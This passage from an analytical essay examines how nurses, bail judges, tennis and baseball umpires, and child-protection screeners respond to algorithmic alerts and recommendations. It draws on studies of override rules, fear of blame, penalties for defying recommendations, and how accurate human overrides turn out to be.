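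In some of the promising systems, a person reviews the risk score before ward staff are alerted. Taj and colleagues include a study of 19 hospitals in which remote nurses reviewed hourly scores for patients who might be deteriorating for any reason. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet introduced the system, though this study was not randomised either. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on how staff receive and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy.

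Checking a sepsis alert delays treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. About 10% of the septic patients in Wong and colleagues' four health systems died in hospital. If the 4% is a relative increase and the delay itself causes it, a 15-minute check would raise that risk to about 10.1%, or one extra death per 1,000 septic patients. At a precision of 13% to 26%, the model would wrongly flag roughly 2,800 to 6,700 other patients for every 1,000 septic patients it flagged. Giving all of them antibiotics and large volumes of fluid could easily do more harm than the delay. This assumes that the check wrongly clears almost nobody and is done within 15 minutes, but a nurse with too many patients may take far longer.

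### The nurse at UC Davis

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises the story, Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

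The hospital described the rules differently. It said that the protocol was recommended but not required, that an alert was only a starting point, and that nurses were not disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. Even by this account, disagreeing with an alert takes more effort than following it, because the nurse has to call the physician and argue the point.

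Over-trust can't explain what Beebe did, since she said she thought the alert was wrong. But drawing the blood may still have been the right policy. A blood test is closer to a check than to treatment, and cancer patients are especially vulnerable to infection. At the precision Wong and colleagues found, testing every flagged patient would mean four to eight tests per case of sepsis, which seems a modest burden. The negative result doesn't show that the test was a mistake, because most flagged patients would test negative even under a good policy.

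A case in Nevada involved a much riskier action. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis flag for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency-room nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, so her kidneys might not cope with the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids rather than dopamine. In both accounts, Hart objected and a doctor changed the treatment. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

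Hart found the reason for caution just by looking at the patient. A protocol could let nurses draw blood immediately but require that someone look at the patient before anyone starts fluids.

It is uncertain how often nurses face such conflicts. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 31% said they weren't allowed to override it, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 17% could override it themselves. Nurses' unions have campaigned against hospital AI, so the respondents may not be typical. Nurses can also trust AI too much. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a nurse trainer in Michigan who finds that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

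AI can also reduce needless action. The University of California, which runs UC Davis, says that every emergency patient might once have gone through the full sepsis protocol, and that an AI model now helps staff spare those who aren't seriously at risk. Acting on every flag would be an improvement over treating everyone.

### What gets an alert obeyed

The number of alerts is only part of the explanation. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted alerts about faulty prescriptions into reminders, warnings and mandatory alerts. The table compares how often each kind stopped a prescription with how often doctors accepted other drug alerts.

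| Alert | Number shown | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|
| All medication alerts, Canadian study | 850,672 | 2% |
| Prescription reminders | 52,146 | 1% |
| Prescription warnings | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory prescription alerts | 3,427 | 97% |
| Gene-based painkiller alerts | 2,361 | 63% |

Rare alerts worked well, but the hospital's warnings were more common than its reminders and stopped prescriptions far more often. The hospital presumably kept the higher levels for more dangerous mistakes, so some of the difference reflects doctors' sensible judgement. Enforcement probably explains some of it too.

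It also matters who has to do the work. A doctor who acts on a drug alert has to find another treatment and perhaps explain it to the patient. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of the gene-based painkiller alerts, while rheumatologists accepted 43%. Changing a painkiller that a patient with arthritis has relied on for years is harder than swapping one for a few days. With a sepsis alert, the person who gives the order may do little of the work. In Nevada the charge nurse gave the instruction, Hart would have had to carry it out, and the patient would have borne the risk.

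Having to give a reason for overriding an alert seems to be a weak deterrent, since doctors who had to select one from a list still overrode most of the kidney-disease alerts. Needing someone else's approval is a bigger obstacle because that person may be busy, may say no and will know who asked. Some child-protection agencies likewise require a supervisor's approval before staff ignore a high risk score.

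Medicare's administrators also made timely sepsis care a core quality indicator for hospitals. The bundle of steps consists of blood cultures, a lactate test, intravenous fluids and broad-spectrum antibiotics. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes an alert that paged staff when care for a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss the three-hour deadline. The alert substantially increased the amount of care delivered on time. But cultures often came back negative, and doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, even though the patients had seemed clearly septic at the start.

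A negative culture doesn't rule out an infection, so not all of that treatment was needless. A hospital that tracks only whether staff completed the bundle on time won't find out how much was needless. If it also recorded how often doctors stop the antibiotics within a day or two because they have found another cause, a nurse who questions an alert would have figures to cite.

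## Bail judges with algorithmic advice and tennis umpires under electronic review

Some nurses believe they need a doctor's approval to depart from a sepsis alert. In 2011, bail judges in Kentucky could override a recommendation much more easily, by giving a pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone. The recommendations still changed the judges' decisions, and the way the state introduced them lets researchers estimate the size of the effect.

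After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may require money bail, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, could not pay $7,500, and spent 83 days in jail. A judge's mistake is public when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble and turned up for trial.

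### What changed in June 2011

Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24, adding points for factors such as another pending case (seven points) or a past failure to appear in court (two points). Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the points. On 8 June 2011 a new state law, meant to reduce the number of people in jail, began recommending release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

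In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tracks decisions without money bail, or "lenient bail", across roughly 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet before the law took effect judges had chosen lenient bail in only about a third of cases.

The simplest estimate compares risk groups over time. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

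Albright then compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The judge also hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and people just above the cut-off are more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those two differences existed before the law, so Albright measures the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off before and after the law and subtracts the earlier gap from the later one.

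| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate versus high risk (13 versus 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low versus moderate risk (5 versus 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 percentage points in the top row are an increase of roughly 40%, since only 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had previously ignored it, part of the increase comes from those judges starting to take the "moderate" rating into account.

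The bottom row helps to estimate the size of that part. Defendants on either side of the lower cut-off got the same recommendation, so only the label can explain a change there. The gap before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. If so, the label accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, and the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or about 30% to 40%.

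This range is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, which makes the 80% a rough estimate. If the true figure were 50%, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero. A separate check of people with a score of 0 who were arrested for a misdemeanour is more reassuring. Judges learn nothing new from the label "low risk" in these cases, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

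Older accounts of the study give a larger effect. In a March 2024 draft, Albright put the increase at 50% for marginal cases, and McKay's article uses the same figure. Albright's most recent abstract gives 30% to 40%.

### Whether the recommendation protected judges from blame

Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if all it did was convey that risk. Albright therefore argues that it changed the consequences judges face for a mistake. She told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature instead of the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the state recommended the release.

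Other explanations also fit. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from a law they thought they should respect, or because they were persuaded that the state was jailing too many people. Overriding it took a little effort, which might matter to a judge with a long list of calls. The recommendation could also have informed judges in a way that Albright's test doesn't rule out. The label "moderate" ranks a defendant as riskier than a low-risk one but doesn't specify how great the risk is. A judge who learns that the legislature thinks moderate-risk people can go home might reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than the word suggests. Albright has become more cautious about her explanation. The 2024 draft described "reputational cover" and the 2025 version reduced liability, while the latest abstract refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

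Interviews with judges elsewhere make protection from blame a more plausible explanation. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. Several feared appearing in the news if someone they released hurt another person. One judge admitted using the score to defend a decision he already thought was right, calling it "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up.

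The judges did not follow the scores consistently. When a score was inconvenient, they announced their decision "despite" it. Esthappan watched one judge interrupt a public defender, who was citing a low score, to detain a man charged with an offence involving a high-capacity magazine. Esthappan concludes that judges do not suffer politically for decisions harsher than the score suggests. This may help explain why Kentucky's judges overrode so many recommendations to release, even though following one gave them some protection.

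In Kentucky, then, the recommendations protected lenient judges from blame. A recommendation protects a judge who follows it, so a recommendation to detain would make release riskier for the judge. Albright gives the example of a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. She also cites research by Hausman on US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

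An employer who wants staff to stop acting on every flag could use the same effect by setting rules for clearing flags, much as an agreed list of serious drug interactions would give doctors a standard to cite. The rules would have to be good, because they would protect careless dismissals as well as careful ones.

### An extra penalty for defying the machine

McLaughlin and Spiess work out what happens when an error has worse consequences for the decision-maker because it went against a recommendation. The added consequences could be an audit, public criticism or the decision-maker's own regret. Their model can be put in terms of bail using three quantities: q is the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend or miss court if released, N is the harm from detaining someone who would have done neither, and L is the harm from releasing someone who does either.

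Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of qL, and detaining them has an expected cost of (1 − q)N. A judge who wants the lowest cost should detain when qL is the larger of the two, which means when

q > N / (N + L)

Now suppose that the system recommends detention, and that a judge who releases the defendant anyway and turns out to be wrong pays an additional personal cost D. For the judge, release now costs q(L + D), so the judge detains when

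q > N / (N + L + D)

A larger D makes the right-hand side smaller, so the judge detains defendants at lower risk, even though the judge's opinion of any of them has not changed. A penalty for needlessly detaining someone against a recommendation to release raises the threshold, so the judge releases more people. Both penalties make judges follow the recommendation more often, and if the penalties are large enough, judges defy it only when they are certain.

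An invented example shows the damage this can do. If N is 1 and L is 4, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. Suppose the system puts 100 defendants at 24%, and the judge knows this score with or without a recommendation. After hearing from the defendants, the judge can tell that 60 have a risk of only 10% and the other 40 have a risk of 45%.

A judge who faces no extra penalty releases the 60 and detains the 40. Six of those released cause harm, for a loss of 24, and 22 of those detained would have caused none, for a loss of 22. The total loss is 46. If the system recommends detention and D is 7, the judge's threshold falls to about 8%, so the judge detains all 100 and the judge's knowledge of the defendants is wasted. Of the 100, 76 would have caused no harm, so the total loss is 76.

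The recommendation was sensible given the system's information, because releasing all 100 would have produced a loss of 96. But issuing it raised the loss from 46 to 76. In a group that the system scores at 60%, where half are really at 30% and half at 90%, the judge would detain everyone anyway, so a recommendation to detain them does no harm. The designer should therefore keep the recommendation for high scores and let the judge decide borderline cases without one.

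McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar conclusion for judges who get the algorithm's information only through its recommendation. Withholding a recommendation then also withholds information. But if the designer had already chosen the best cut-off for a judge who faces no extra penalty for defying a recommendation, moving it slightly loses almost no useful information. The judge can also decide the cases that no longer carry the penalized recommendation without the distortion, so a small move helps more than it hurts. Under some technical conditions, and at least for small penalties, the algorithm should give the penalized recommendation less often.

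This undoes only part of the harm. In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the machine each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the numbers add up to at least 1. With N and L both set at 1, the system should recommend detention when its number is above 0.5, and the average loss is 0.125 per defendant. If D is 8, the average loss rises to 0.165. Moving the cut-off to 0.62 lowers it to about 0.155, reversing roughly a quarter of the increase. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider letting the system answer "don't know" when the evidence is unclear, and show that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

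Their penalty doesn't quite describe Kentucky, where the recommendation plausibly reduced the blame for errors made by following it. They also assume that the judge would weigh the two errors correctly without advice, but a judge who sees only the public mistakes probably wouldn't. Suppose that fear of blame makes a wrongful release feel 12 times as bad as a wrongful detention, instead of 4 times. The judge then detains anyone whose risk is above about 8%, and a recommendation to release that removes the extra blame moves the threshold back to 20%. So Kentucky's recommendations may have improved bail decisions. To show that they did, we would need to know how many of the additional people released went on to offend and how much jail would have harmed them.

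### How good judges' overrides are

The penalty also does less harm if judges have little to add. In the example, the judge could tell the 10% defendants from the 45% ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether real judges can do this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The study period was October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

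A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. To make the test fair, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, they compare that group with the 70% who have the lowest risk scores.

The other problem is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers use the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in a given score range had been released.

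They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crime, which makes it less likely that the judges were ignoring missed court dates to focus on danger.

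This is the best evidence for following the machine, and it weakens the usual assumption that a human check must add something. For most of these judges, a penalty for overriding the algorithm would probably have prevented more mistakes than it caused. The result still depends on estimates for people whom no judge released, and on one city's algorithm. It concerns which defendants should be released, given how many are, and does not show whether the algorithm's cut-off for recommending detention is right.

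The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also set money bail more often, which probably freed some dangerous people who could pay and jailed some harmless people who could not. The better judges were more likely to require counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges placed far more on demographic factors such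 as race.

The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. They became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. They may have been alarmed, or they may have feared being the next judge in the news.

A court with enough data could show each judge how their overrides had turned out, and ask only those with poor records to get a second opinion. This could reduce the mistakes that would continue if every judge were free to override, without losing what the best judges contribute, as penalising every override would. The court would also have to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, because otherwise a judge who overrides the algorithm only to detain people would appear never to make a mistake.

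Elections change how much blame a judge has to fear but don't change the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the additional detention did little for public safety.

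A judge's trust in an algorithm is unlikely to rise before an election and fall soon after, so over-trust is a poor explanation here. The judges may have wanted the protection of the recommendation, or they may have wanted to look tough and would have detained more people even without an algorithm. If they became equally harsh towards defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the recommendation probably wasn't the cause.

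### Tennis umpires who can be overruled

Wrong decisions are hard to identify in bail cases but easier to identify in tennis, where a ball lands either in or out and cameras have recorded where since the mid-2000s. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied what happened when professional men's tournaments began letting Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, overrule umpires in 2006.

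Umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. A player could then challenge a call, and the stadium screen would show where the ball had landed. This removes one of the main difficulties in interpreting the other cases, because umpires could not over-trust advice they had not yet seen. Hawk-Eye could affect a call only through the prospect of a public correction or lessons from earlier ones.

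Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches without electronic review with 589 matches that had it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods, including those nobody challenged. When balls landed within 20 millimetres of the line, umpires judged 42.8% of them to be in without review and 49.0% with it. These figures are adjusted for differences between the matches.

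Under electronic review, umpires made more errors of one kind and fewer of another. For balls that landed just outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls just inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. If umpires had only looked more carefully, both rates should have fallen.

The two mistakes cause different problems. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the players carry on, and a successful challenge usually settles the point at once. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be resumed if Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. That decision may well anger one of the players too, in front of a full stadium that has just seen the first mistake on a screen.

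Umpires shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, even though these were more likely to be exposed. Among calls within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. An umpire who wanted only to avoid being overruled might have shifted towards "out" calls instead. The shift suggests that umpires cared more about how awkward a correction would be than about how often one would happen.

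Learning could explain some of the shift. People tend to see a fast ball near a line as out, and replays may have taught umpires to allow for this. Within matches, umpires became less likely to repeat a mistake that Hawk-Eye had just corrected. This change was about nine points larger after a mistaken "out" call, which fits the idea that those corrections were more unpleasant. Umpires may also have made that mistake more often and so had more to learn about it.

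The comparison between periods also has weaknesses, because tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though in the same direction.

With electronic review, umpires' overall error rate on balls within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, though this could be chance, so they did not seem to become careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. On serves landing within 20 millimetres, probably the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. After corrections, about 9 of every 100 close calls were still wrong, compared with about 14 before review, so players were better off overall if mistaken "in" and "out" calls do equal harm. If a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much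 harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change in umpires' behaviour would make the system less valuable than a count of its corrections suggests.

An employer who reviews only the AI flags that staff dismissed creates a similar imbalance. Also reviewing a random sample of the flags that staff acted on would make wrongly dismissing a flag and wrongly acting on one more equally uncomfortable.

### Baseball's new challenges

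Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire behind home plate judges whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask a camera system to check the call. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. Players challenged 8,447 calls in the 2026 season and won 53.6% of the challenges.

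Lee and colleagues measured where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and how consistently they applied it. They projected the 2015 to 2025 trends to 2026 and compared them with what umpires did that year. The edge moved closer to the automated zone than the trend predicted, but consistency largely followed its earlier trend.

The tennis umpires moved towards one kind of call, while the baseball umpires moved towards the machine's definition. The effect of a reversal on play may explain the difference. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the play is usually over before the umpire's call, so reversing the call either way mostly just corrects the count. With no interrupted rally to argue about, umpires have less reason to prefer one error. Players can still create an imbalance by challenging one kind of call more than the other. Almog and colleagues cite another 2026 baseball study, by Michopoulos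 and colleagues, which found that this can shift umpires' decisions within a game.

Baseball also changed its official definition of the strike zone in 2026, so umpires may have been adapting to the new definition as much as to the threat of review. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but both changes took effect for every umpire at the same time. Their comparisons within games avoid most of this problem. After the system overturned a call, umpires changed how they judged later pitches near the same edge of the zone. The effect did not consistently last into the next game.

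## A child-protection hotline where ignoring a high score needs a supervisor

The staff who screened calls to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not find out what happened to the families they decided about, whereas umpires learn within seconds whether a challenged call was right. In August 2016 the county began giving these screeners a risk score for each family, and it made investigation the default for the highest scores. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with one of those scores.

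### What the screener sees

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. It can choose whether to investigate other reports, most of which allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it chooses. A screener reviews the allegations and the family's records, then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses child-protection, court, jail and birth records for everyone named in the report, but does not use race. Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

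The first version of the tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the higher score. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the example of two siblings who scored 12 and 7 for removal but 15 and 11 for another report, so the screener would have seen 15. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The third version dates from 2019 and was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues published in July 2026. The county still describes the tool on its website as supporting its screeners.

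If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child of about 16 or younger, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software selects investigation by default. For low-scoring families with older children, a "low-risk protocol" makes not investigating the default. The county has changed the cut-offs over time.

Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report, but not to investigate a low-risk one. Supervisors review every recommendation anyway, so the main extra burden is probably the override itself, which staff must explain in writing. The high-risk default also applies far more often. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the high-risk default covered about 29% of the children in discretionary reports during the tool's first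 two years, a figure that corrected data later lowered to 26%. The low-risk protocol initially covered 4% of reports.

### What an investigation costs a family

An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. The investigation can last up to 60 days and lead to monitoring, compulsory services or, in severe cases, the removal of a child. However, an investigation for neglect can't put a parent on the state's child-abuse register. The tool's documentation, quoted by Cheng and colleagues, says investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families" but can be worthwhile if they give families access to better services.

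How many investigations are needless depends on what counts as a true flag. If a new or existing case for the family counts, 56% of investigated reports were needlessly investigated in 2016 and 2017, after the tool arrived, down from 63% before. If only a child's removal counts, the share is much higher, since about 9% of the discretionary reports the county investigated between 2010 and 2019 led to removal within three months.

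But an investigation is partly a check, like the blood test after a sepsis alert, so opening one may have been right even if it finds nothing. A phone call and old records often aren't enough to tell whether a child is safe. The burden of this check still falls mainly on the family, who may find it frightening.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Soon after the launch, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff could tell when a score was mistaken. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw. Their data covered 11,802 discretionary reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was launched.

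At that time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, which staff could override the same way they can override today's high-risk notice.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score qualified for the label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score qualified for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Label displayed, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Label displayed by mistake | 57% |
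| Score of 11–15 displayed, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 displayed, all other cases | around 30% |

Staff therefore closed about a third of the reports that carried the label, and were more likely to close one when the label was wrong. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Families whose correct score qualified for the label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even one more than 12 points too low. These investigations were often justified. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

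The 57% doesn't measure needless investigations. Many of the wrongly labelled families probably had fairly high scores even after correction, and staff might have investigated them without any label. The county investigated about 45% of all discretionary reports before and after it introduced the tool. A corrected score also doesn't establish whether a child was in danger.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Among reports scored below the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. The override rule doesn't explain this, because those reports needed no special approval to close.

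The recalculated scores may also make the staff look more perceptive than they were. Some scores differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, changed later. If an investigation uncovered that information, the corrected score would be higher partly because staff had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

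### Why some staff followed scores they doubted

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The staff described relevant facts that the tool did not take into account. One screener discounted a parent's old criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. In another case, the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly during a custody fight, which raised the score even though the child was in no greater danger.

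Staff were also mostly concerned with whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A screener could accept that a family's long-term risk was high and still think that a complaint about a teenager missing school did not justify an investigation. Some overrides therefore reflect a disagreement about what the hotline is for, and better predictions would not prevent them.

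Yet some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with a high score against their own judgement. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default, and staff sensed an unspoken limit on overrides. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". This is clearer evidence of self-protection than in most of the other cases, because the staff said they thought the flag was wrong. The supervisor was worried about disobeying the system, which is different from fearing blame for an injured child.

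Effort mattered as well as blame. The designers meant the written explanations to make staff reflect, but staff found them tedious, and some said that when they sent feedback about the tool, they were only told why the score was right. A supervisor who accepts a score to avoid the paperwork may not be afraid of blame. The study interviewed only 13 people, so it can't show how often either motive changed a decision.

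The county had told staff little about how the tool worked so that they could not manipulate it. Screeners guessed at its workings by rerunning it with a relative left out, and one supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Allegheny County DHS (2024) accepted in its review of the research that poor understanding of the tool had undermined trust in it. But it concluded that staff used the tool prudently, and cited the study of the fault as evidence that they did not rely on it too much. Staff may catch many errors and still give in to the tool in some cases where they would rather not.

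### What happened to the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating everyone who scored 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in decisions made by staff using the tool was nine points.

The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and got gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points. In the original study, the tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it. With the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers decided they could not say which was better.

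The size of the gap depends partly on the hypothetical policy, which would have investigated 58% of all the children, a larger share than staff investigated in either racial group. If the cut-off were the "mandatory" label instead, the same data imply a gap of about 12 points, still wider than the staff's. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

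For the county, the more useful comparison is with its staff's decisions before they had the tool. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, the gap narrowed only slightly, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer series of 79,725 discretionary reports and found that the tool narrowed a gap of about 11 points by 3.3. They also found that it narrowed the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. An earlier draft, which the county cited in 2024, put that reduction at 73%. Two of Rittenhouse's coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so they are not disinterested judges of it.

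Most of the narrowing came from high-scoring families, to whom the default applies. At least in the first year and a half, investigations of the highest-scoring families rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. So some of the narrowing seems to have come from investigating more white families, which is an improvement only if those investigations were worthwhile. Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer missed cases among high-scoring families and fewer needless investigations among the rest, for both Black and white children. But they judged both kinds of error by whether children were later removed from their homes, and a court is unlikely to remove a child whose family nobody has investigated, even if the child is in danger.

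Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, found a similar shift. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall, falling for lower-risk children and rising substantially for higher-risk ones. The share of investigated children whose families then had a case opened fell by a fifth. Other policy changes probably explain most of that drop, rather than needless investigations caused by the default, because the share fell almost as much for abuse reports, which the county always investigates.

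### How judgement survived the rule

Allegheny's rule made flags harder to dismiss, but staff still dismissed many of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons. Screeners heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, so they could still see the correct information when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions without the tool, before it existed. Cheng and colleagues describe a procedure for the tool's first version in which screeners made their recommendation before running it, like the radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

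Some of that protection may be weakening. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and staff believed they disagreed with it less than before. The study of the fault covers only the tool's first 17 months, so it can't show whether newer screeners would catch the same errors.

Needless investigations also burdened the agency's own staff. One supervisor, under pressure, sent caseworkers high-risk reports to investigate, and they complained. The supervisor had trouble explaining the decision because the caseworkers could not see the score. One screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers. As in the opening model, other people bore most of the burden of acting, but here some of them were colleagues, who could object more effectively than reported families usually can.

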